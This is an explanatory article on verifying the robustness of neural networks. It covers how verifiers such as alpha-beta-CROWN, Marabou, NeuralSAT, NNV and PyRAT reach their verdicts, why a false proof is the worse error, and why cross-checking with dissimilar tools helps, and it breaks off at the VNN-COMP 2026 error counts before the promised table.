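# Cross-checking neural network robustness verdicts with dissimilar verifiers

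## What does a robustness verdict claim, and why ask a second verifier?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region makes a network misbehave. Such a proof covers every input in the region, while testing can check only a finite number of them. The demand for verifiers comes from safety-critical uses. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) lists medical devices, self-driving vehicles and power grids, and points out that small changes to an input can cause large and unexpected changes in a network's output.

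Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. One safeguard is to run two or more separately developed verifiers on the same problem and trust a proof only when they agree. How much this helps depends on what a verifier's answer means.

### The robustness query

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), the output is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In between, the numbers pass through layers. Each layer multiplies the vector that reaches it by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector of biases $B_i$ and applies a simple function $\sigma$ to every entry, so that, in the notation of *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026),

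$$x_i = \sigma(W_i x_{i-1} + B_i).$$

The usual choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often omits it, as in the networks of *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). Training fixes the weights and biases, so the verifier treats them as constants. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because without them the network would be a single linear formula. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with $n$ of them can follow up to $2^n$ different linear formulas, depending on the input.

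A toy network with one input $x$, two ReLUs and two classes has scores $f_A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $f_B(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. At $x = 1$, class A scores 1 and class B scores 0, so the network predicts A. At $x = 1.6$, class A scores 1.6 and class B scores 1.8, so it predicts B.

Local robustness is the requirement that small changes to one particular input leave the prediction alone. Take an input $x_0$ with correct class $y$ and a permitted change $\varepsilon$. The network is robust at $x_0$ if

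$$f_y(x) > f_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and every class } k \ne y.$$

The distance $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single entry, so the region is a box. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, every pixel may change independently by up to 0.01. Troxell and colleagues express the condition using the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in the box is above zero. For the toy network at $x_0 = 1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the box runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and the smallest margin is 0.2, so the network is robust there. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the box reaches 1.6, where the margin is −0.2, so the network is not robust.

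No program can try the points of a box one by one, so verifiers turn the requirement round and look for an exception:

$$\text{is there an } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ and a class } k \ne y \text{ such that } f_k(x) \ge f_y(x)\,?$$

A robustness query consists of a network, an input region around a point (here, a box) and an output condition. The verifier must determine whether any input in the box violates the condition. If none does, the network is robust on the box.

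Two file formats carry the query. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the trained network's weights and the graph of operations that connects them. It is a general format that the verification community adopted, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that it still lacks a formal semantics, an exact mathematical account of what each operation does. VNN-LIB states the property as constraints on input variables X and output variables Y. For example, `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))` restricts the search to inputs on which class 1 scores at least as high as class 0. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), VNN-LIB replaced the private formats that each verifier used before 2020, so two tools can read the property from the same file.

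The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, also uses these formats. Its organisers run all the entrants' tools on a common set of queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round.

### SAT, UNSAT and unknown

The names of the verdicts come from satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. SAT means that a violating input exists, and the verifier returns one, called a witness or counterexample. UNSAT means that no violating input exists, so the property is proved. The names can be confusing because UNSAT is the desired result. The competition also writes "violated" for SAT and "holds" for UNSAT. The third outcome, unknown, covers every run that stops, times out or fails without a verdict.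 On the toy network, a correct verifier could return SAT with the witness 1.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.6$, and UNSAT for $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the answer depends on how ties are treated, because the box ends at 1.5, where both classes score exactly 1.5. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) requires the correct class to win outright, so the tie counts as a violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) only requires that no other class beats it, so the tie passes. Two bug-free verifiers using these different definitions would contradict each other. Giving both the same VNN-LIB file removes this conflict, provided they parse the inequality in the same way.

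An UNSAT verdict covers less than the word "proved" suggests. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, note that the guarantee holds only for small regions around individual points, so a proof about one photograph of a stop sign does not cover the next photograph. Verifiers also mostly treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, with rounding at every step. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which comes out as 0 in single precision and as 1 in double precision. They argue that the theoretical network and the deployed one are therefore different things, and that verifying one does not verify the other. Roy and colleagues make this gap explicit in VNN-LIB 2.0, where the person writing a query can give the variables the type `real`. By doing so, the writer permits the solver to ignore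 rounding and acknowledges that the result may be unsound for the network as executed.

A sound verifier never gives a false proof, meaning an UNSAT verdict on a query for which a violating input exists. A complete verifier always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. The literature does not use "complete" uniformly. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. They observe that completeness alone is then easy to achieve, because a program that searches for violating inputs and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, even though its verdicts are not proofs. At least one competition entrant, SobolBox, works somewhat like this. It samples and optimises over the input box and can return UNSAT based on that search. Its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

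Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a sound and complete verifier can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. To save time, many tools give up completeness and compute slightly pessimistic limits on the scores. When the limits are too loose to prove robustness, a sound but incomplete tool should return unknown. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides the field into complete and approximate verification.

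Soundness in this sense is a property of an algorithm on paper. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rigorously designed verifier may still have implementation bugs that can cause it to produce false proofs.

### Why a false proof is the worse error

A verifier can wrongly return SAT for a network that is robust, which is a false alarm, or UNSAT for one that is not, which is a missed violation. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), soundness prevents missed violations and completeness prevents false alarms.

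A false alarm wastes a little time but is easy to expose, because it comes with an input. Anyone can check that the witness lies inside the box, run the network on it and compare the scores. If a faulty verifier returned 1.3 as a witness for the toy network, one evaluation would give 1.3 for class A and 0.9 for class B, showing that the input is not a counterexample.

A false proof usually comes with nothing to check, because there is no input to run. The only direct way to refute it is to find a violating input, which is the problem the verifier was supposed to have solved. Violating inputs can also be rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.51$, the toy network fails only between 1.5 and 1.51, about one per cent of the box. If a network with ten inputs failed only when every input fell in a range that narrow, random sampling would find a violation about once in $10^{20}$ tries. Real attacks follow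 the network's gradients and do far better than random sampling, and Troxell and colleagues say that these attacks often expose non-robust cases quickly. But an attack that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, and Zhou and colleagues trained networks with planted violations that strong attacks missed.

Some verifiers output, with each verdict, a proof that a separate program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that these proofs are tied to one verifier and don't help test others. But with most tools, a user who receives UNSAT can rely only on the tool's reputation. Benchmarks also rely on trust in the verifiers. According to Troxell and colleagues, the competition counts a query as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample, on the assumption that the verifiers are sound.

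### The case for a second verifier

This problem arose in formal methods before it arose for neural networks. Witulski and Leuschel (2014), in *Checking Computations of Formal Method Tools*, wanted safety-critical projects to be able to rely on ProB, a checker for specifications in the B language. Proving ProB correct was impractical, as it is for many such tools, which run to tens or hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Instead, they wrote a second tool, pyB, which recomputes ProB's results in a different programming language. It took one programmer roughly 1,000 hours. If the two tools disagree, one of them has a bug and a person investigates. If they agree, confidence goes up, because an independently developed tool is unlikely to show the same bug on the same input, though Witulski and Leuschel rightly call this only a hope.

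Suppose a violating input exists but verifier A returns UNSAT. On its own, this false proof looks like any other proof. If verifier B gets the same query, works correctly and finishes, it returns SAT with a witness, and the conflict exposes the error. So if two tools rarely err and do not err together, a false proof by one will usually show up as a disagreement with the other. Running both tools and comparing their verdicts is a cross-check.

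People also run several verifiers on one query for a different reason, which is that no single tool is best on every problem. *CHCVerif* (2025) defines a portfolio as several tools or configurations working on the same problem so that their strengths complement each other. About a third of the entries in SV-COMP 2025, a competition for software verifiers, used a portfolio or an automatic choice between algorithms. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes a parallel portfolio, in which several strategies start together and the user gets the result of whichever finishes first.

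Running verifiers as a parallel portfolio and taking the first verdict improves speed and coverage but not trust. The portfolio returns a false proof whenever a faulty tool finishes first, so each added tool is another possible source of false proofs. A cross-check waits for verdicts from two tools and accepts a proof only if both are UNSAT, so a false proof gets through only when both tools err on the same query. This reduces coverage, because both tools must be able to prove a query, while a portfolio needs only one that can.

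The redundancy argument rests on three conditions.

Cross-checking can expose a false proof only if the second tool reaches a verdict. If verifier B returns unknown, its result doesn't conflict with verifier A's, and A's false proof goes undetected. This is most likely on hard queries, where a single strong verifier may be the only one to finish. Zhou and colleagues point out that, in the comparisons benchmarks and VNN-COMP rely on, nobody can readily test whether a proof is sound when one verifier reports it and no other can falsify the property. The effect of a false proof then depends on the acceptance rule. Requiring both tools to prove the property rejects the false proof, along with many correct ones, while accepting any proof that no other tool contradicts lets it through.

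A disagreement between verifiers shows that something is wrong, but not which tool is at fault. Checking the witness normally settles the question, so the competition places the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. Settling it is harder when the witness is so close to the decision boundary that rounding determines the predicted class.

**The errors are not shared.** This depends on how independent the tools are. In *Dissimilar tools*, which discusses aircraft software, Pothon (2015) calls two tools dissimilar when they meet the same requirements and measures have been taken to prevent both from making the same error on the same input. He does not allow the tools to share code components such as libraries. Even ProB and pyB fail to meet that standard because they use the same parser, so an expression it parses incorrectly will reach both tools in the same wrong form.

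Agreement between two verifiers can be substantial evidence when they work in truly different ways. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification* (2026) re-verified 24 variants of small control programs for industrial machinery with a second tool that uses an unrelated decision procedure. The verdicts matched in all 24 cases, which the paper treats as strong evidence that they do not depend on the tool. The setting was favorable, though, because both tools reached a verdict every time and the intended answers were already on record, so the only remaining concern was a shared error.

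Software engineering researchers have long studied that possibility experimentally. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that program versions written by separate developers failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two verifiers therefore cannot be assumed independent just because different universities built them. It matters how much they differ internally, beginning with how each one reaches its verdict.

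## How do different verifiers reach a verdict on the same network?

A network small enough to solve by hand makes the differences between verifiers easy to see. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The query is whether $y$ can reach 2.5 anywhere in that box. A robustness query has the same form, with $y$ as a rival class's score minus the correct class's score and a threshold of 0. The inputs to the two ReLUs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$.

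The true maximum of $y$ is 2, so the correct verdict is UNSAT. Most verifiers reach this verdict by computing an upper bound on $y$. A bound below 2.5 proves the property. If the bound is 2.5 or more, the true maximum may still be below 2.5, so the verifier must refine its calculation or return unknown.

### Four ways to bound the output

The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is far too high because $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$, while $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. Intervals record only the range of each value, so the calculation allows both to equal 2 at once.

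Linear bounds keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. The graph of a ReLU is a bent line. If its input ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the straight line between the two ends of the graph never falls below it:

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ this is $h \le 0.5z + 1$. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

$$y \le 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

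The $x_2$ terms cancel, so this bound is tighter than the interval bound, but the verdict is still unknown. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, each ReLU outputs 1 while the line allows 1.5. These two errors of 0.5 account for the gap between the true maximum of 2 and the bound of 3.

A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus fixed multiples of noise symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The inputs are $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. Each ReLU's graph lies in the band between $0.5z$ and $0.5z + 1$, so $h_1 = 0.5z_1 + 0.5 + 0.5e_3$, where the new symbol $e_3$ gives the position within the band. Treating $h_2$ the same way with a symbol $e_4$ gives

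$$y = 1 + e_1 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5e_4,$$

which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit is again 3, so the verdict is again unknown. The lower limit of −1 is worse than the 0 that intervals gave.

Splitting into cases removes the error. Each ReLU is either active, with $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$, or inactive, with $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$. Once both ReLUs have a fixed state, a linear formula gives $y$ exactly.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Largest $y$ |
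|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | active | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 2.5, so the verdict is UNSAT. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ cases, so practical verifiers use bounds that are quick to compute to avoid checking most of them.

### Linear bounds with branch and bound: alpha-beta-CROWN

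Alpha-beta-CROWN, whose team is led from the University of Illinois, won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. At its core, it runs the linear calculation above on a graphics processor (GPU) for many cases at once.

The tool first bounds the input of every ReLU. A ReLU whose input range does not cross zero is stable, meaning it is always active or always inactive, and needs no approximation. The tool bounds each unstable ReLU with an upper line and a lower line, then substitutes these lines backwards from the output until only the network's inputs remain. The input range determines the upper line. The lower line, $h \ge \alpha z$, is valid for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the tool can tune the slopes by gradient ascent and stop at any time without making the bound wrong. In the worked network, both ReLUs enter $y$ with positive weight, so only the upper lines matter and tuning $\alpha$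 leaves the limit at 3.

When the limit is inconclusive, the tool splits an unstable ReLU and bounds each half separately. This is branch and bound. Suppose it splits $h_1$:

- With $h_1$ inactive, $y \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 \le 2$, which proves this branch.
- With $h_1$ active, $y \le 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3$, which is inconclusive. Splitting $h_2$ as well gives $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and neither exceeds 2.

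The proof has three final cases instead of four, because one linear bound covered two of them.

Each split also adds a constraint, such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ when $h_1$ is inactive. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use this constraint well, so it takes the maximum over the whole box. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with an adjustable multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for each split. For example, the largest value of $x_1 + x_2$ is 2 over the whole box but at most 0 in the branch. In that branch $-\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is never negative, so adding it to the expression still gives a valid upper limit, and $\beta = 1$ lowers the limit to 0. Wang and colleagues reported that their method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch-and-bound methods that call a linear programming solver, a general optimiser for linear constraints, at each step.

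*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that bound propagation alone is incomplete and that branching makes it complete. For a ReLU network, the tree of splits is finite and the network is linear at each leaf, so the bound there is exact if it fully accounts for the split constraints. Completeness therefore depends on the branching and on the multipliers (or exact solver) that handle those constraints at the leaves. Soundness depends on every bound computed along the way.

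The 2026 version has further techniques for cutting down the tree. One of them turns a refuted branch into a new constraint for the rest of the search. Let $a_i$ be 1 if ReLU $i$ is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the tool refutes a branch in which the ReLUs in a set $P$ are active and those in a set $N$ are inactive, then not all of those states can hold together, so

$$\sum_{i \in P} a_i + \sum_{i \in N} (1 - a_i) \le |P| + |N| - 1.$$

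*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives this inequality. In the worked network, refuting the branch with $h_1$ inactive gives $1 - a_1 \le 0$, so $h_1$ must be active. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem and its tightened bounds to a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles linear constraints and yes-or-no variables.

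A verifier can produce a false proof whenever it computes a bound that is too tight. Suppose a bug in an early layer gave $z_1$ and $z_2$ an upper bound of 0.5. The upper line would become $h \le 0.2z + 0.4$ and the limit on $y$ would become $0.4x_1 + 0.8 \le 1.2$. The verifier would then "prove" that $y$ cannot reach 1.5, although $y = 2$ at $(1, 0)$. The inferred constraints can spread such a mistake, because a wrongly refuted branch also rules out inputs elsewhere in the tree.

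### Constraint solving: Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou comes from the tradition of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine true-or-false choices with arithmetic. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

Marabou treats the whole query as a set of constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. For the worked network the constraints include

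$$x_1 + x_2 - z_1 = 0, \qquad x_1 - x_2 - z_2 = 0, \qquad h_1 + h_2 - y = 0,$$

with $-1 \le x_i \le 1$, $y \ge 2.5$ and the two ReLU conditions. Marabou also adds a helper variable $a_i = h_i - z_i$ for each ReLU (a different quantity from the indicator above), which is never negative. A case split then only changes one bound: $a_1 \le 0$ makes $h_1$ active, and $h_1 \le 0$ makes it inactive.

Before Marabou searches, its preprocessor simplifies the query. It propagates bounds through the constraints, drops ReLUs that turn out to be linear, merges variables that must be equal and removes constants. At each state of the search, Marabou then computes CROWN-style linear bounds by default, which would give the limit of 3 here.

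Marabou next runs a procedure called DeepSoI, which relaxes the ReLU conditions and looks for the assignment that violates them least in total. In the worked network, the assignment $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $h_1 = h_2 = 1.25$ satisfies everything except the ReLU conditions, which require $h_1 = h_2 = 1$. The total violation is 0.5. It cannot go lower, since the $h$ values must add up to 2.5 and the true ReLU outputs add up to at most 2. An assignment with zero total violation would have been a witness. Because the total stays positive, Marabou splits the ReLU that it estimates to have the largest effect on the violation, and repeats the procedure.

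A branch ends when its linear constraints contradict each other. With both ReLUs active, adding up the three equations gives

$$2x_1 + a_1 + a_2 - y = 0.$$

But $x_1 \le 1$, $a_1, a_2 \le 0$ and $y \ge 2.5$, so the left side is at most $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ and cannot be 0. The multipliers used in the sum, here 1, 1 and 1, prove that the branch is empty. Farkas' lemma, a result in linear programming, guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory set of linear constraints. Marabou can record them for every branch. The tree of splits and its multipliers then form a certificate that a separate program can check with simple arithmetic.

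Wu and colleagues call Marabou's core procedure sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints, but the program runs it in floating-point arithmetic. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier built on Marabou that writes its proofs in a standard format, so that an independent checker can verify them in arbitrary-precision arithmetic. If a set of multipliers fails Marabou's own numerical check, the proof contains a marked gap for another solver to fill. The proofs do not cover preprocessing, so if the preprocessor wrongly merged two variables, the result would be a valid proof about the wrong network.

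Requiring certificates also reduces coverage. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 queries about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The proof mode supports only some of Marabou's features.

Marabou placed second in the 2023 competition, but it did not enter in 2025 and is not among the thirteen tools that entered in 2026. It is still available for a cross-check. *Verifier Backends*, part of the documentation for the network specification language Vehicle, lists only Marabou as a supported verifier. But the latest competition results give no evidence about how reliable the current version is.

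NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, entered in 2026 and placed fourth. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, designed it around a technique from satisfiability solving called conflict-driven clause learning. Each ReLU gets a true-or-false variable, $v_i$, which is true when the ReLU is active. A clause is a condition that says at least one of several such statements must hold. On the worked network the search could run as follows:

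1. With no ReLU fixed, the linear bound gives $y \le 3$, which is inconclusive. The solver guesses that $v_1$ is false.
2. With $h_1$ inactive, $y \le 2$, which contradicts $y \ge 2.5$. The solver learns the clause "$v_1$" ($h_1$ must be active) and withdraws the guess.
3. The clause forces $v_1$ to be true. The bound is 3 again, so the solver guesses that $v_2$ is false. Then $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$, another conflict, and it learns "$v_2$".
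4. With both ReLUs active, a linear programming solver finds $2x_1 \ge 2.5$ impossible. No guess remains to withdraw, so the verdict is UNSAT.

Learning saves no work in a network with two ReLUs, because the solver examines the same three cases as branch and bound. Learning helps in larger networks. If the solver has learned that at least one of $h_2$ and $h_3$ must be active, then making $h_2$ inactive anywhere in the tree forces $h_3$ to be active, and the solver skips the branch where both are inactive. NeuralSAT also restarts when a search takes too long, dropping its guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and then tries a different order of splits. Duong and colleagues found that learning and restarting together increased the number of problems solved by 53% on a hard benchmark.

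According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), NeuralSAT then gained parallel search and a way to detect ReLUs that become stable during the search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that a prototype with these additions solved twelve times as many problems as NeuralSAT. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports list the same code version for NeuralSAT, so the entry apparently did not change.

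The learned clauses follow logically from the query, so they do not affect soundness as long as each conflict is real. If rounding or a bug makes a feasible case look impossible, the resulting clause persists through every restart and can exclude a counterexample from all later searches. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows that clauses can be soundly reused in a new query if it concerns the same network and allows only a subset of the old inputs and outputs. Clauses from a robustness query with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ therefore carry over to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ around the same point, but reusing them in the other direction could produce a false proof.

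### Star sets: NNV and nnenum

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, compute the set of outputs that the network can produce and then check whether it touches the forbidden region. Both represent sets as stars. A star consists of a centre $c$, directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}.$$

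A zonotope is a star whose coefficients can each range freely between −1 and 1. A general star is more flexible because its constraints $C\alpha \le d$ can represent a split exactly.

In the worked network, the input box is a star with coefficients $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first layer changes the centre and directions but leaves the constraints unchanged, giving the points $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$. The first ReLU cuts this star in two. One part has the extra constraint $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and keeps its values. The other has $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, and its first coordinate becomes 0. The second ReLU cuts each part again, so four stars reach the output. A linear programming solver finds that the maximum values of $y$ on these stars are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Together the stars cover exactly the range from 0 to 2, so the verdict is UNSAT.

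Exact stars can provide the complete set of counterexamples as well as a verdict. If the question were whether $y$ can reach 1.5, the star with both ReLUs active would give all its violating inputs, those with $x_1 \ge 0.75$ and $x_2$ between $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The NNV team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, mentions this ability.

The exact method has the same exponential growth as case splitting, so both tools try a faster method first. An approximate star keeps one set instead of cutting it, and adds the constraints $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h \le 0.5z + 1$ for each ReLU. On the worked network this again gives 3. In the competition, NNV first samples the input region for counterexamples. If it finds none, it applies a coarse approximate star method, then a tighter one, then the exact method where feasible. Its developers choose the starting point for each benchmark.

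Nnenum also uses several levels of approximation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had added zonotopes and CROWN-style single upper and lower linear bounds, so the families of methods already overlap within one tool. Nnenum's developers claim that it is complete for ReLU networks. NNV is complete only when its exact method runs to the end.

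An exact star method can produce a false proof by wrongly discarding a star. The tool uses the range of a ReLU's input to decide whether the ReLU cuts a star. If rounding moves the lower limit from slightly below zero to slightly above it, the tool treats the ReLU as always active and ignores the inactive part. A linear programming solver can also wrongly report a very thin star as empty. With approximate stars, an incorrect relaxation for some layer type would exclude outputs that the network can produce.

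### Zonotopes: PyRAT and CORA

Abstract interpretation analyses programs by running them on sets of values instead of single values. Each operation must return a set that contains every possible result. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, apply this method to neural networks and represent the sets mainly as zonotopes.

The calculation that gave $y = 1 + e_1 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5e_4$ is one pass of this kind. It is fast, but any zonotope that encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU also contains points off the graph, so a single pass is incomplete. Both tools therefore split the problem into cases. PyRAT splits the input box on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

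Splitting the input box works because smaller boxes give narrower ranges for $z$. In the worked network, cutting $x_1$ at 0 gives a limit of about 1.33 for the lower half, which proves that half, and 2.67 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half at 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof with three boxes. Plain intervals can also complete the proof, but more slowly, since $x_2$ must be halved repeatedly into eight slices before the limit drops to 2.25.

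CORA splits inputs and ReLUs at the same time, and it also uses the forbidden region to discard inputs. The zonotope formula allows $y$ to be at most $x_1 + 2$. A violation needs $y \ge 2.5$, so any violating input must have $x_1 \ge 0.5$. The tool can throw away the rest of the box. On what remains, $z_1$ and $z_2$ range from −0.5 to 2, the upper line becomes $h \le 0.8z + 0.4$, and

$$y \le 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \le 2.4.$$

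That proves the property without any splits. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN gained a related technique called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a branch that the bounds have already ruled out. Its developers reported that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half on networks used to certify the stability of controllers.

These shortcuts are sound only if no discarded input reaches the threshold. Suppose a bug made the limit come out as $x_1 + 0.9$, which never exceeds 1.9. With a threshold of 2.5, the tool would discard every input and return UNSAT, which would happen to be correct. With a threshold of 2, which the network reaches at $(1, 0)$, the tool would also discard every input, including that witness, and wrongly return UNSAT.

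Kaulen and colleagues report the PyRAT team's claim that the tool is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. CORA's entries describe an enclosure of the output set, which is a soundness claim, and do not mention completeness.

### What an UNSAT verdict claims

All of these tools can return "UNSAT" on the same query, and the competition gives the same points for each correct one, but what "UNSAT" means depends on the tool.

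| Tool | How it reaches UNSAT | What the verdict claims |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | a proof, with no stated allowance for rounding; runs in 32- or 64-bit arithmetic |
| NeuralSAT | clause learning with linear bounds | a proof; it can also output a certificate |
| Marabou (not in 2026) | case splits and linear programming | a proof from a sound and complete procedure; optional certificate |
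| nnenum | star sets at several levels of precision | a proof; complete for ReLU networks |
| NNV | star sets, or sampling | a proof, or a probability, depending on the mode |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | a proof that allows for rounding when run on a CPU |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting, input refinement | a proof by enclosure, with no stated allowance for rounding |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | high confidence, without soundness |

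PyRAT differs from most of the others in how it handles rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real arithmetic. A tool that computes its bounds in ordinary floating point can get an upper limit that is slightly too low. The standard remedy is to round every upper limit up and every lower limit down. In single precision, this turns an upper limit of $2^{24} + 1$ into $2^{24} + 2$ instead of $2^{24}$. Rounding never matters in the worked network because its weights are so simple, but trained weights rarely are. If the question were whether $y$ can reach 2, a computed upper limit of 1.9999999 in each leaf would falsely prove that it cannot.

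PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification in 2025, when the tool ran on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they claimed it "on CPU" but chose a machine with a GPU, so some of that year's verdicts may come from computations that the claim does not cover. The competition entry also does not specify whether the bounds hold for the ideal real-valued network despite rounding inside the verifier, or for the network as a computer actually runs it. The distinction matters because, as Szász and colleagues argue, these are different networks.

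A proof certificate does not always remove the rounding problem. Isac and colleagues point out that NeuralSAT's proofs contain less detail than Marabou's, and that its proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic. A checker that rounds can accept a proof that a checker using exact arithmetic would reject.

NNV's probabilistic mode gives a weaker guarantee. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that runs the network on sampled inputs and estimates where further outputs will fall. A simple version for the worked network would draw 999 random inputs and record the largest $y$. The probability that a thousandth random input exceeds that value is at most 1 in 1,000. NNV's method is more elaborate, but its guarantee also covers only randomly drawn inputs and allows rare violations that an attacker could search for. NNV offers this mode because it works better for large networks and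 inputs. The team's newer Python tool, n2v, which also entered in 2026, has a probabilistic mode too.

SobolBox relies on the output range that its search has found, which lies inside the true range, whereas the other tools compute a range that should contain every possible output. On the worked network, SobolBox would probably find the maximum of 2, because $y = 2$ along the whole edge where $x_1 = 1$, and it would correctly return UNSAT. If the network had a narrow spike up to 2.6 elsewhere, the search could miss it, and SobolBox would still return UNSAT.

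Labels such as "sound and complete" hide these differences. Vehicle's documentation applies that label to Marabou, NNV and alpha-beta-CROWN. It lists an older tool, Neurify, as incomplete, but *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) classifies it as complete. Anyone who cross-checks two tools therefore needs to know which mode produced each verdict. If NNV's probabilistic mode and SobolBox both return UNSAT, the user has no proof, because both results come from sampling and could miss a rare violation.

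Complete verifiers also leave queries unsolved in practice, because every run has a time limit. König ran five complete CPU-based verifiers, including Marabou and nnenum, on 2,500 robustness queries for ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. At least one tool solved 1,913 of them, but all five solved only 42. Three GPU-based verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN, did better on the same number of queries. At least one solved 2,308, and all three solved 948. A cross-check needs only two tools to finish, so a well-chosen pair would cover more queries than the full set of tools solved in common. Still, many queries that one tool can solve will have no second verdict to compare.

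## How often have verifiers been wrong, and did comparison reveal it?

VNN-COMP is the largest running comparison of neural network verifiers, and its organisers count the wrong results. In 2026, thirteen tools from eleven teams competed in the regular track, which had 3,373 queries from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to score. Tools may skip benchmarks, and most skip some. The tools returned about 25,500 verdicts in total, of which the organisers counted 1,135 as wrong.

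The organisers do not usually know the right answers. They count a SAT verdict as wrong if its witness is missing or fails when they run the network on it, and an UNSAT verdict as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid witness. Comparison therefore exposed every false proof in the count, but the count omits any that no other tool could refute.

### The 2026 count

The table combines several lists that Ladner and colleagues published. The share is the number of wrong verdicts divided by all the verdicts the tool returned.

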